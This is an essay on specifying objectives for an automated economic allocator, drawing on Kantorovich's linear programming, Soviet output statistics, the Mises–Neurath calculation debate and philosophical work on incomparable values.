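A specifier can avoid hidden weights by keeping goods in separate rows. Two goods can safely share a row if the people who use them would accept one in place of the other at a fixed ratio, which is true of red and green apples but not of potatoes and beef. If the town has a single row for food, the allocator can fill it with whatever crop takes the least labour and electricity. Existing statistics are often too coarse for this purpose. Eurostat assigns every traded product to exactly one class of material and admits that the choice is ambiguous for finished goods, since a washing machine is part steel, part plastic and part copper. But more rows require more measurement and more trade-off rates. A linear objective needs one rate for two goods and 999 for 1,000.

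Even a narrow row can hide differences in quality. In *The Data*, their study of Soviet output statistics, Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) found that the "silk fabrics" in the official figures were chiefly rayon. Tonnes of grain also differ, because wet grain weighs more. A hundred tonnes of grain at 20% moisture contain 80 tonnes of dry matter and would weigh only 93 tonnes if dried to 14%. Statisticians therefore convert crop weights to a standard water content. A planner should too, because otherwise a farm that dries its grain properly will appear to have lost some of it. Ore needs conversion factors that differ from mine to mine. Where no conversion makes sense, as with silk and rayon, the specifier has to split the row.

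How useful a good is can depend on where and when it is available. Firewood in a mountain village in January is far more useful than the same firewood at a port in July. Koopmans's empty railway cars were also identical, and the problem was where they stood. A specifier can treat the same good at another place or in another week as a different good, but a ledger of 1,000 goods in 50 places over 52 weeks would then have 2.6 million entries. National accounts are far less detailed. They are annual, and the latest year that EU countries must report is two years old, so an allocator that revises its plan every night would need its own meters and stock counts.

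People often want a stock, such as houses, more than a flow, such as the concrete used each year to build them. The EEA estimates that the EU has 344 tonnes of material per person in buildings, roads, machines and other lasting goods. Of the 14.4 tonnes that Europeans use per person each year, over 6 go into this stock, and more than half of that only maintains or replaces it. In 1970 that share was 8%. If an objective counts tonnes of new housing, the allocator can score higher by demolishing sound houses and rebuilding them. If it counts the stock of houses, empty ones in abandoned villages count as much as occupied ones. A better measure would be the number of people with a dry, warm room, which the allocator could raise by building, repairing or moving tenants into empty homes. Stocks of natural resources should also be recorded separately, because coal output doesn't show how much coal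 is left.

Counting people with a warm room moves from measuring outputs towards measuring effects on people, which Neurath's profiles were meant to record. Effects are closer to what people care about but harder to trace to a plan. A clerk can count clinic visits the same day, but to learn how much illness the clinic prevented, the town needs a comparison with what would have happened without it, and may have to wait years for the answer.

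Measuring health effects can also reintroduce a common unit. UNEP measures the harm from fine airborne particles in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health. To combine them, someone must decide how many years with damaged lungs are as bad as one year lost to an early death. A specifier who doesn't want to make that judgement can report deaths and illness separately.

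### Measuring Soviet output

Western economists faced the problem of adding physical quantities when they tried to measure Soviet industrial growth, because they didn't trust the official total in roubles. According to the CIA, Soviet statisticians reported industrial growth of 5.7% in 1977, above the planned 5.6%. Yet output fell short of the plan for more than two-thirds of the products whose figures were published.

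The CIA blamed the difference on two faults in the total. It was a sum of each enterprise's gross output, so coking coal counted once as coal and again as part of the steel made with it. The more important fault was inflation, because an enterprise could bring out a slightly different machine at a higher price and the statisticians would record the higher price as growth.

The economists therefore went back to tonnes, metres and numbers of machines, but these figures had defects too. Nutter and his colleagues found that the authorities published data selectively and gave almost no absolute output figures from 1938 to 1956. Definitions were vague, and managers had a motive to exaggerate because their superiors judged them by the same figures. Nutter and his colleagues still thought the series could be used with care, partly because the figures were consistent with each other and with changes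 that outsiders could observe.

But a list of physical series has no single growth rate, so the CIA's analysts combined the series using fixed prices and weighted each branch of industry by its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other enterprises. The choice of weights made a large difference. In 1972, processed food was 23.4% of Soviet industry by gross output but 11.0% by value added, while machinery was 24.5% by gross output and 32.3% by value added. The physical data kept disguised inflation out of the index, but the weights still came from prices.

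The town can't avoid this either. If it moves from 100 tonnes of food and 300 visits to 130 tonnes and 200 visits, which the hand method makes possible, food rises by 30% and visits fall by a third. To calculate an index of total output, we multiply each good's growth by its share of the original total and add the results.

| Visits that count the same as one tonne | Food's share at the start | Change in total output |
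|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −17.5% |
| 3 | 50% | −1.7% |
| 9 | 75% | +14.2% |

The left-hand column gives the trade-off rate from the town's objective. Whoever chooses the weights for an index of output also chooses a trade-off rate, which determines whether the town's measured output has grown or shrunk.

Weights matter much less when all products grow at similar rates. If every product grows by between 4% and 6%, so does any weighted average of them. Similar growth rates may partly explain why two economists, working from targets for individual products, estimated planned Soviet growth for 1971–75 at 7.9% a year, when the official figure was 8.0%. Weights matter more when an allocator compares efficient plans, because switching from one plan to another increases the output of some goods and reduces that of others.

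### Checking the accounts

Physical accounts are still useful to an allocator. If 50 tonnes of steel enter a bicycle works, 40 leave as bicycles and 4 as scrap, and the stock of steel is unchanged, then 6 tonnes are unaccounted for. An inspector can find this gap without knowing what a bicycle is worth, and can use the same calculation to audit the works' reports. Eurostat runs checks of this kind on a larger scale, comparing its material accounts with separate statistics on production, trade, energy and farming. A planner can also use these accounts to reject a plan that needs more steel than the mills will make.

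A planner can't use the checks to decide which gaps are worth investigating. Countries still have to estimate some quantities, including sand and gravel. If the EU's figure for non-metallic minerals, which include sand and gravel, were wrong by 10%, the error would be about 0.7 tonnes per person, or half the footprint of all metals, and it might harm nobody. Eurostat publishes its accounts in thousands of tonnes, so they wouldn't show a few kilograms of mercury missing from a factory, even if the mercury had gone into a river.

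## Turning the accounts into an optimisation problem

An allocator needs a quantity to maximise before it can pick a plan from the physical accounts. The Soviet mathematician Kantorovich found a way to reduce goods measured in different units to a single number without first pricing them.

### Complete sets

In 1937 the Soviet Plywood Trust asked Kantorovich how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. Each machine peeled some kinds faster than others, and the trust wanted its output in fixed proportions. His solution produced 5% more output than dividing every machine's work in those proportions. He set out the method in a 1939 booklet, translated as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960).

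The booklet opens with an easier case, a workshop that makes an item from two parts.

| Machines | First parts per day | Second parts per day | Second parts lost per first part made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 milling machines | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| 3 turret lathes | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| 1 automatic lathe | 30 | 80 | 2.7 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. It finishes 86 if the turret lathes make only first parts, the automatic lathe makes only second parts, and the milling machines split their time so that the workshop makes equal numbers of each. Kantorovich maximises the number of finished items, so he doesn't need to know what each part is worth.

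He found the best division of work by giving each kind of part a number that he called a resolving multiplier. Suppose a first part counts as 2 second parts, and each machine makes whichever part gives it the higher total. The turret lathes then make first parts and the automatic lathe makes second parts. The milling machines get the same total either way, so someone still has to decide how to split their day. If a first part counts as only 1.8, the milling machines all switch to second parts and the workshop finishes 60 items. At 2.2 they all switch to first parts and it finishes 80. The multipliers work like prices, although nobody buys or sells anything.

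The same objective works for the town when its only way of growing food is the original one, which uses power. The council fixes how many clinic visits should go with each tonne of food, and the allocator produces as many of these sets as it can.

| One set | Hours per set | MWh per set | Sets made | Left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne, 5 visits | 14 | 11 | 71.4 | 114 MWh |
| 1 tonne, 3 visits | 10 | 9 | 100 | nothing |
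| 1 tonne, 1 visit | 6 | 7 | 128.6 | 229 hours |

A resource's shadow price is how much the best attainable value of the objective rises when one more unit of the resource is available. With 5 visits in a set, labour is the bottleneck. Another hour of labour adds a fourteenth of a set, but another megawatt-hour adds nothing, so electricity has a shadow price of zero. With 1 visit in a set, electricity is the bottleneck, so another megawatt-hour adds a seventh of a set and labour has a shadow price of zero. With 3 visits, labour and electricity run out together. An extra hour of labour alone then adds nothing, but losing an hour reduces output by a tenth of a set, so labour has no single shadow price.

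The council never stated a trade-off rate between food and visits, but each plan implies one. If it asks for 5 visits per tonne, another tonne of food would mean 2 fewer visits under the resulting plan, whereas if it asks for 1 visit per tonne, another tonne would mean 6 fewer. Gardner (1990) points out in *L. V. Kantorovich* that the plywood problem mentions no prices, costs or profits, "although presumably some value idea lies behind the planned output mix". The engineers didn't have to consider that value idea because the state had already set the mix.

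Counting sets makes sense for engines and wheels, since a fifth wheel is little use to a car that needs four, but it makes less sense for food and medicine. If the town has 100 sets of 1 tonne of food and 3 visits, a 101st tonne that arrives without 3 more visits does not raise the objective, although people could eat it.

### A weighted sum and its dual

Kantorovich allowed for factories with no assigned mix, which would maximise the total rouble value of their output. The town has no roubles, but its council can set a weight directly. If a tonne counts as 4 visits, the allocator maximises 4F + V, and the best plan is again 100 tonnes and 300 visits, equivalent to 700 visits.

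This is a linear programme, because the objective and the limits on resources are all sums of quantities multiplied by constants. Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, which puts values on the resources. Let an hour be worth u visits and a megawatt-hour be worth w. The dual looks for the lowest total value of the town's resources at which neither good counts for more than the resources that go into it:

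minimise 1,000u + 900w

4u + 6w ≥ 4 (a tonne of food)

2u + w ≥ 1 (a clinic visit)

with u and w not negative. Suppose some u and w satisfy these conditions. Then the output of any feasible plan counts for no more than the resources it uses, and it can't use more resources than the town has. So no plan can be worth more than 1,000u + 900w.

To find the lowest such total, we can treat both conditions as equations, since the town produces both goods. They give u = 0.25 and w = 0.5, so the resources are worth 250 + 450 = 700, the same as the plan. Since no plan can exceed this total, the plan must be the best one, and the total must be the lowest possible. According to Gardner, Kantorovich didn't discover this duality theorem, which David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published in 1951. His multipliers are some of the values the dual yields.

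The 0.25 is the gain, in clinic visits, from one extra hour of labour. With that hour, the allocator would make an eighth of a tonne less food, which frees electricity for the clinic, and provide three-quarters of a visit more. The lost food counts for 0.5 visits, so the net gain is 0.25.

The shadow prices are useful to people who never see the whole plan. A farmer who thinks of the hand method, which takes 8 hours and 2 MWh per tonne, can work out that each tonne uses labour and electricity worth 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 visits. A tonne counts for 4 visits, so the method is worth adopting.

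But when the allocator adopts the hand method, it closes the clinic. The best plan is now 190 tonnes and no visits, worth 760. An hour and a megawatt-hour are each worth 0.4, so a visit uses resources worth 1.2 but counts for only 1. Before the discovery, any weight between 2 and 6 led to 100 tonnes and 300 visits, so the council didn't need to choose the weight precisely. Now any weight above 3.33 leads the allocator to close the clinic. An allocator that counts sets of 1 tonne and 1 visit would instead use the discovery to raise tonnes and visits from 128.6 each to 146.2 each.

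### Why efficient plans have trade-off rates

A council that picks a plan from the frontier without setting weights still ends up with a trade-off rate, as Koopmans's result about efficient plans implies. Each feasible plan can be plotted as a point, with tonnes on the horizontal axis and visits on the vertical. In the town these points form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two feasible plans passes only through feasible plans. The points that offer more of both goods than the chosen plan also form a convex region, and because the plan is efficient, none of them is feasible. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Here the line passes through the chosen plan, and its slope is a trade-off rate at which no feasible plan scores higher.

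Kantorovich used this argument in 1939 to prove that his multipliers exist. It means every efficient plan in a convex problem maximises some weighted sum, however people arrived at it. Such a plan therefore implies trade-off rates even without market prices. Whoever chooses the proportions, the weights or the plan itself also chooses a rate, or a range of rates if the plan is at a corner.

The argument fails without convexity. Suppose the farm and the clinic share a hall, and converting it back and forth takes 400 hours in any week when the town does both. The town can still have 500 visits or 150 tonnes, but a mixed plan has only 600 hours. No feasible plan dominates the mixed plan of 100 tonnes and 100 visits. In a weighted sum, that plan scores higher than 500 visits only if a tonne counts for more than 4 visits, and higher than 150 tonnes only if a tonne counts for less than 2. No weight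 satisfies both conditions, so an allocator that maximises a weighted sum would always leave the town without food or without a clinic.

An allocator that counts sets of 1 tonne and 1 visit would find the mixed plan. But no set of prices could guide the people who carry it out, because at any prices one of the extreme plans is worth more. If food can be stored and patients can wait, the town could do better by alternating. A week of all clinic followed by a week of all food averages 75 tonnes and 250 visits a week, while a mixed plan with 75 tonnes allows only 150 visits.

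Real production has many such lumps. Half a hospital scanner is useless, and a power station costs a great deal before it generates anything. McAllester's optimality condition for his automated economy covers only small changes to the plan, and he warns that a plan can meet it without being the best, or even good.

### What this does to the dispute between Mises and Neurath

The dual is a general way to calculate the common unit for inputs that Mises thought only a market could supply. Cockshott (2008), in *Calculation in-Natura, from Neurath to Kantorovich*, takes this as a refutation of Mises. He reads Mises as assuming that complex planning has to maximise one number, which can only be money. Kantorovich instead maximises the degree to which a plan meets its targets.

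Cockshott illustrates this with an invented economy that can get electricity from dams or windmills. Dams flood fertile valleys, while windmills leave the land free for farming. With 104,000 workers, the best plan has 541 windmills and no dams. With 50,000, it floods two of the four valleys and has only 23 windmills, because there are too few people to both farm the valleys and make the farm machinery. Mises thought a similar choice, between a watercourse and a coal mine, was too complicated to make without prices. The computer makes this one from physical data, but Cockshott first had to specify that households want 3 units of food for each unit of energy.

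This weakens Neurath's case against using a single unit, because the number of sets is itself a single unit. Shadow prices also appear whenever someone tries to maximise something with scarce resources, even without money.

He could reply that a trade-off rate calculated from a plan describes the town's farms and clinics, not its values. People who choose 71 tonnes and 357 visits don't have to believe that a tonne is worth 2 visits, or that any such figure exists. This reply seems right to me for one town making one choice, but it works less well when many offices choose separately.

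Suppose a second town has the same resources and methods. The first has chosen 5 visits per tonne and the second has chosen 1. Each plan is efficient for its own town. If the first town grows one more tonne, it loses 2 visits, and if the second grows one tonne less, it gains 6. For each tonne shifted this way, the towns together would have the same amount of food and 4 more visits, provided that food or patients can travel. Kantorovich made the same point about factories that would gain by exchanging some of their work. The towns would discover this gain only by comparing their rates.

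Kantorovich got into trouble over something similar. According to a story that Gardner retells, a railway-carriage works in Leningrad used his method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Steelworks in the region had relied on that scrap, and the party summoned Kantorovich on a charge of sabotage. The carriage works had counted as waste what the steelworks counted as a raw material, so a plan for both would have needed a single value for scrap.

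Neither man was entirely right. A large economy needs a common unit for its inputs, as Mises said, but it can calculate one without a market.

Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan proposing a reform of the prices used in planning, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. Cockshott describes one of Kantorovich's later examples, in which the official valuations made children's clothing unprofitable, so factories maximising the value of their output would make too little of it. With the right valuations, each factory's most profitable output would also be what the plan required. In 1959 Kantorovich renamed his multipliers "objectively determined valuations", partly, Gardner says, to avoid being accused of holding the subjective theory of value. The name is misleading because the valuations hold only for a given target, and the mathematics does not make that target objective.

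### What published planners maximise

Later designers of planning algorithms have mostly kept Kantorovich's division of labour. Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, starts from a list of target outputs and writes: "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at." His program maximises what he calls harmony. It subtracts the square of each good's shortfall, measured as a fraction of the target, and adds only a small bonus for exceeding a target.

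This formula implies trade-off rates that nobody entered. Suppose the town's targets are 120 tonnes and 360 visits, which it can't reach. When both goods are short by the same percentage, a tonne is worth 3 visits, because 1% of the food target is 1.2 tonnes and 1% of the clinic target is 3.6 visits. If an official doubles the clinic target as a precaution, a tonne becomes worth 6 visits at equal percentage shortfalls. But the clinic also starts much further below its target, so the allocator has more reason to move resources towards it.

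In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) designed a planner that would supply basic goods directly to citizens and leave the rest to the market. It assigns each person to a profile, which lists the goods that people of that kind should receive. The planner divides the amount it delivers of each good in each profile by the amount listed, and the plan's "humanity" is the lowest of these fractions. For example, a plan that delivers all the listed bread but half the listed insulin scores 0.5. This measure is close to Kantorovich's complete sets, extended to different kinds of people.

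Whoever writes the profiles therefore sets the trade-off rates. If the town promises 120 tonnes of food and 360 health care visits, the best plan delivers 100 tonnes and 300 visits, or 83% of each promise. If it promises 600 visits instead, the best plan delivers 71 tonnes and 357 visits, or 60% of each promise. Residents get 29 fewer tonnes of food because the town promised more health care.

The planner also counts damage, such as carbon from meat and milk. Samothrakis adds this up over time instead of taking the worst case, using a function that weights each kind of damage. He doesn't say what the weights should be, or how much humanity a given amount of damage is worth. He leaves scarce goods out of the plan, partly because he expects multi-objective optimisation to produce "a wealth of equally non-satisfactory solutions". That is sensible for his purpose, but an allocator without a market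 would have to allocate those goods too.

He suggested that profiles could come from buying habits, direct questions and votes. In the 2021 journal version, *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services*, he called the objection that a planner would not know what to compute "still very valid". He answered that most people have the same top priorities, such as food, shelter, electricity and health.

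By 2024 Samothrakis had moved away from fixed targets. He argued that solving input-output equations isn't really planning, since it only reproduces a set of goods that the market has already discovered. He proposed that planners favour goods with "commodity power", meaning those that people can turn into many other things. Water has much more of it than a ready meal. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers measure the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. This is attractive when nobody knows what people will want, but the average depends on which rewards are included and how often each one appears. If most of them are about cooking, flour will look more powerful than bandages.

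Other planners adjust their targets to consumer demand, using the loops that compare what people pay in tokens with what a good costs. The cost can be labour time or a shadow price, but shadow prices themselves depend on the targets being corrected. Suppose the clinic charged tokens and residents would pay as much for a tonne of food as for 3 visits. If the town starts with a target of 5 visits per tonne, a tonne costs only 2 visits, so planners raise the food target. If it starts with 1 visit per tonne, a tonne costs 6 visits, so they lower it. Either way, if they make small changes, they arrive at 100 tonnes and 300 visits, and residents' spending has determined the trade-off rate.

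The most recent models still have this problem. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (2025) has a central planner that maximises value added across a whole production chain, at prices fixed and known in advance. McAllester also starts from consumer prices, and uses the dual to value goods that consumers never buy, such as engines. Under those values, every production process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. But he has to keep remeasuring consumer prices as output changes, so the objective changes while the allocator is pursuing it.

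*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* uses a separate program to score a simulated planner. The planner estimates demand, solves the input-output equations and prioritises essential industries. The scoring program measures eleven kinds of loss, including unmet essential needs, corruption and administrative cost, and adds them up with randomly drawn weights. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of two simulated markets, and its loss was lower under all 25 sets of weights. Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, the paper's author, warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, for instance, and in a typical run 40.7% of the market's industries have no firms.

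Drawing the weights at random shows whether a result depends on them, but it doesn't avoid the need to choose them. When the loss is a weighted sum, averaging it over many random draws gives the same answer as using the average weights once. Here the draws weight all eleven losses alike, apart from some extra weight for essential needs and rights. So on average a point of corruption counts about as much as a point of administrative cost, and few people would choose that weighting on purpose.

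An allocator can also follow its objective too exactly. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) points out that an optimal plan has no margin, so a small deviation in the wrong direction breaks a constraint. The paper looks for ranges of output within which the economy stays balanced and GDP stays close to its maximum. In the town, the plan for 100 tonnes and 300 visits fails if one worker goes home an hour early. A plan for 90 tonnes and 290 visits leaves 60 hours and 70 MWh spare. If a tonne counts as 4 visits, this margin reduces output by the equivalent of 50 visits a week, but the council can't calculate that reduction without the weight.

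### How much computing it takes

People once thought that planning an economy would take too much calculation to be possible. Cockshott's older paper repeats a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine. Kantorovich's method took five or six hours by hand for problems like the plywood one, and even in 1990 Gardner thought no computer could handle a detailed plan for a whole economy. By 2008, according to Cockshott, supercomputers were solving linear programmes with up to a billion variables.

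In Samothrakis's experiment, an ordinary desktop computer took under 20 seconds to work out how much an economy with 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods must make of each to meet demands fixed in advance. The computer did not have to choose between better and worse plans, so we can infer little from the timing about how long optimisation would take. The data were also imaginary. Plans with all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a power station, can take far longer to solve than linear programmes of the same size.

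*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) revives the computational objection in a different form. It considers the problem of deciding, for any economy describable in its formal language, whether some allocation achieves a stated policy objective. The paper proves that this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This rules out a general method for all such economies, but an algorithm can still completely solve a narrower class, such as linear programmes with a finite list of goods and methods.

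For the planners described here, setting the target is therefore a bigger obstacle than the computation. Samothrakis may well be right that nearly everyone ranks food and health near the top, but that doesn't determine how much of one to give up for more of the other.

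## Deciding which plans can be ranked

The objectives in the last section score each plan, so an allocator using them can rank any two plans, but people often can't. For example, with the hand method available, the town council could choose either 100 tonnes of food and 300 clinic visits or 130 tonnes and 200 visits. After a long meeting, its members may still think that neither plan is better. Whoever specifies the objective then has to decide whether the allocator should rank the two plans anyway.

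### Units, comparisons and judgement

Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends calling two values incommensurable when they share no cardinal unit, meaning a unit that measures how much better one thing is than another. Two things are incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better", "worse" or "equally good", holds between them in the respect that matters. Other philosophers define the terms differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz used the two words interchangeably, for cases where neither thing is better and the two aren't equally good.

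People can compare things without a common unit, though Raz's usage makes it easy to think they can't. The council can reject a dominated plan without one. Most people would also prefer 130 tonnes of food and 200 visits to no food and 500 visits. Neither of these plans dominates the other, but a town needs food, so people can rank them without an exact trade-off rate.

Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, use different terms. Strong comparability means that a single comparative term ranks all the options. It implies strong commensurability if the ranking is cardinal, and weak commensurability if it is only ordinal. Weak comparability means that conflicts between values can't be reduced to one value, but people can still choose rationally using practical judgement.

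| Term | What the council can say about two plans |
|---|---|
| Strong commensurability | The first is worth 20 visits more than the second |
| Weak commensurability | The first is better, but by no particular amount |
| Weak comparability | The first is better for patients and the second for feeding people, so we have to use our judgement |

Martinez-Alier and colleagues defend weak comparability, a position they trace to Neurath. They argue partly that "good" needs a noun to go with it, since a good economist is a person but not necessarily a good person. In the same way, a place can be a good habitat and a poor farm, and there may be no further fact about whether it is a good place. This explains why a single ranking might not exist, but a programmer can't learn from it what the judgement consists of.

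### A test with two extra visits

Suppose the allocator offers the council a clinic plan, with 100 tonnes and 300 visits, and a food plan, with 130 tonnes and 198 visits. The food plan is slightly wasteful, because the town could provide 200 visits with the same food. The argument then has three premises:

1. Neither the clinic plan nor the food plan is better than the other.
2. The food plan with 200 visits is better than the food plan with 198.
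3. The food plan with 200 visits is still not better than the clinic plan.

If the two original plans were equally good, any plan better than one would also be better than the other. But by premises 2 and 3, the improved food plan is better than the original food plan and not better than the other original plan. So the two original plans are not equally good, and by premise 1, neither is better than the other.

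Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. In her example, someone can't decide between careers in law and philosophy, and adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't settle the choice. The council can use the argument as a test. If its members were undecided because they valued a tonne at exactly 3.4 visits, each plan would be worth 640 visits to them, and two extra visits would settle the choice. If the extra visits make no difference, the council has no exact rate.

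Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose the clinic plan stays fixed while the visits in the food plan rise from 0 to 300, and that the food plan is worse at 0 and clearly better at 300. If the food plan were always worse than, better than or equal to the clinic plan, then either one added visit would turn it from worse to better, or the plans would be equal at a single number of visits, with the food plan worse at one visit fewer and better at one more. Chang finds it hard to believe that so small a change could make this difference when the things compared are so unlike. The intuition is weaker for clinic visits than for careers, since someone who values a tonne at 3.4 visits accepts such a switch. The argument therefore shows that the council's ranking has gaps only if its members don't value a tonne of food at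 a fixed number of visits.

### Why the council can't decide

The council may be undecided because it doesn't know enough. Perhaps one plan is better, but nobody knows how much illness 100 extra visits would prevent. The allocator should then look for evidence, for example by running each plan for a season. Chang doubts that ignorance explains every case. A person can taste coffee and tea, judge that neither tastes better, and find that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't beat the coffee. That person seems to have nothing left to find out. A sceptic can reply that people lack the authority over what is best for a town that they have over their own tastes, and that in planning there usually is something left to find out. But if the trials have answered all the council's questions and it is still undecided, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

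If the plans are incomparable, more evidence won't help rank them, because there is no relation to discover. Many philosophers think that nobody can then justify choosing one plan over the other. An allocator that has to pick one should not describe it as the better plan.

People may also refuse to compare things for moral reasons. Raz imagines someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks the offer causes indignation partly because it implies that money and companionship are comparable. He also thinks that people who accept the comparison aren't capable of companionship. Chang replies that most of us would say friendship matters more than money, which is itself a comparison. Residents may be just as indignant if an allocator asks them how many tonnes of food a life is worth, and it should not record their refusal as a missing answer or as a rate of zero.

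Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they don't seem equally creative. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Each step back up the series is an improvement of this kind, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

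She allows an exception when outcomes are ranked only by a Pareto rule, on which one outcome is better than another if somebody gains and nobody loses. A small change can then make incomparable outcomes comparable. Suppose two people's well-being is 10 and 9 in one outcome, and 9 and 10 in another. The rule can't rank them, but if the 9 in the second outcome rises to 10, the second is better. An allocator that only eliminates dominated plans works this way. The gaps in its ranking come from the rule, so they aren't evidence about whether the plans are on a par.

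If two plans are on a par, choosing either is justified. Chang thinks people can also give themselves a new reason to prefer one by committing to it. The council could commit the town to being a place that looks after its sick. The allocator can't make that commitment for the council, so parity is a reason for it to ask people.

John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that "better" is vague, as "red" is. A vague word can be made exact in several acceptable ways, and a statement using it is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose that any rate from 3 to 4 visits per tonne is an acceptable way of making "better" exact for the council. At 3, the clinic plan is ahead by the equivalent of 12 visits, and at 4 the food plan is ahead by 18, so neither is definitely better. Adding two visits to the food plan changes the margins to 10 and 20, and neither plan is definitely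 better even then.

An advantage of this view is that the food plan comes closer to being definitely better as it improves. With 198 visits, it is better at rates above 3.4, and with 205 visits, at rates above about 3.2. According to Broome, all the cases inside the gap look alike on the rival views.

Broome used to rely on a more ambitious argument based on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, which would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome considers the example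 contrived, but he no longer claims that the principle always holds.

On Broome's view, the allocator should tell the council at which rates each plan is better, and the council can then make its own standard more exact. A designer doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute first. More evidence should help only if the council is ignorant of the right rate, and the council can test whether it does. The other three views are all consistent with the same answers from the council, and on each of them the designer would have to invent any single exact rate.

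### What the mathematics requires

A score always produces a complete ranking, but some complete rankings can't come from a score. Suppose the council ranks plans by food first and uses clinic visits only to break ties. This ranking is complete because it covers any two plans. It is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

If a score matched this ranking, then for every quantity of food, a plan with 1 visit would score higher than a plan with none, and there would be a fraction between the two scores. The intervals between these pairs of scores couldn't overlap for different quantities of food, because any plan with more food outscores any plan with less. So every quantity of food would have its own fraction. But if food can vary continuously, there are more quantities between 0 and 190 tonnes than there are fractions,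 so no such score exists.

A computer stores food to a fixed number of decimal places, so a score is possible. If the allocator counts whole tonnes, it can use 501F + V, since the town never has more than 500 visits. If it counts kilograms, the weight on each tonne must be 501,000, and each further decimal place multiplies the weight by ten. It is easier to run the solver twice, first to maximise food and then to maximise visits without giving up any food. This gives the town 190 tonnes of food and no clinic.

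A ranking with gaps needs more than one score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the standard theory of expected utility, conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to rank some options. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for such cases but didn't develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied the theorem. It concerns lotteries, which for an allocator are plans with uncertain results. The ranking may have gaps, but it must be transitive and meet two conditions:

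- Independence: if lottery p is at least as good as q, then a given chance of p, with r otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of q, with r otherwise.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

If the possible outcomes form a compact set, as the town's feasible plans do, these conditions hold exactly when there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

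p is at least as good as q if and only if Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where Eₚ(u) is the average value of u under lottery p. The lexicographic ranking fails the continuity condition. A plan with slightly more than 100 tonnes and no visits beats one with 100 tonnes and 300 visits, however small the extra amount, but when the extra amount reaches zero, it loses.

The council's range of rates gives such a set, consisting of the functions wF + V for every w from 3 to 4. The difference between two plans' scores is linear in w, so the allocator only has to check w = 3 and w = 4. The functions could also represent different people. Dubra and colleagues mention coalitions, where each member has a utility function and the group prefers an option only if no member objects.

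In 1962 Robert Aumann looked for something simpler, a single function that agrees with every ranking people do make. Dubra and colleagues prove that one exists under their conditions. But it also ranks the pairs that people left unranked, and nobody can tell from the function which pairs those were. For the council, using a rate of 3.5 gives a function of this kind. It agrees with every ranking that holds at all rates from 3 to 4, but it also puts the food plan ahead of the clinic plan by the equivalent of 3 visits, a ranking the council never made.

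Picking one function from the set can also lead the allocator to choose a wasteful plan. If the set includes a function that counts only food, that function gives the same score to a plan with 130 tonnes and 198 visits as to one with 130 tonnes and 200 visits, so the allocator might return the plan with fewer visits. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) characterises the rankings that a compact set of functions can represent when each function preserves strict preferences as well as indifferences, which rules out such ties.

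The theorem also implies a position in a dispute about risk. Suppose one schedule yields the clinic plan on windy days and 130 tonnes with 200 visits on calm days. A second schedule swaps the two plans and provides two fewer visits in each. Windy and calm days are equally likely. In either kind of weather, neither schedule's result is better than the other's. But the first schedule offers better versions of the same two plans at the same odds, so its average score is higher at every rate from 3 to 4, and a designer who uses a set of utility functions must prefer it. The philosopher Caspar Hare would also choose the first schedule, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus about such cases.

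### Optimal and maximal plans

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between optimising and maximising. A plan is optimal if it is at least as good as every other feasible plan, and maximal if no other feasible plan is better. The two are the same when every pair of plans can be ranked, but when some pairs cannot, there may be many maximal plans and no optimal one.

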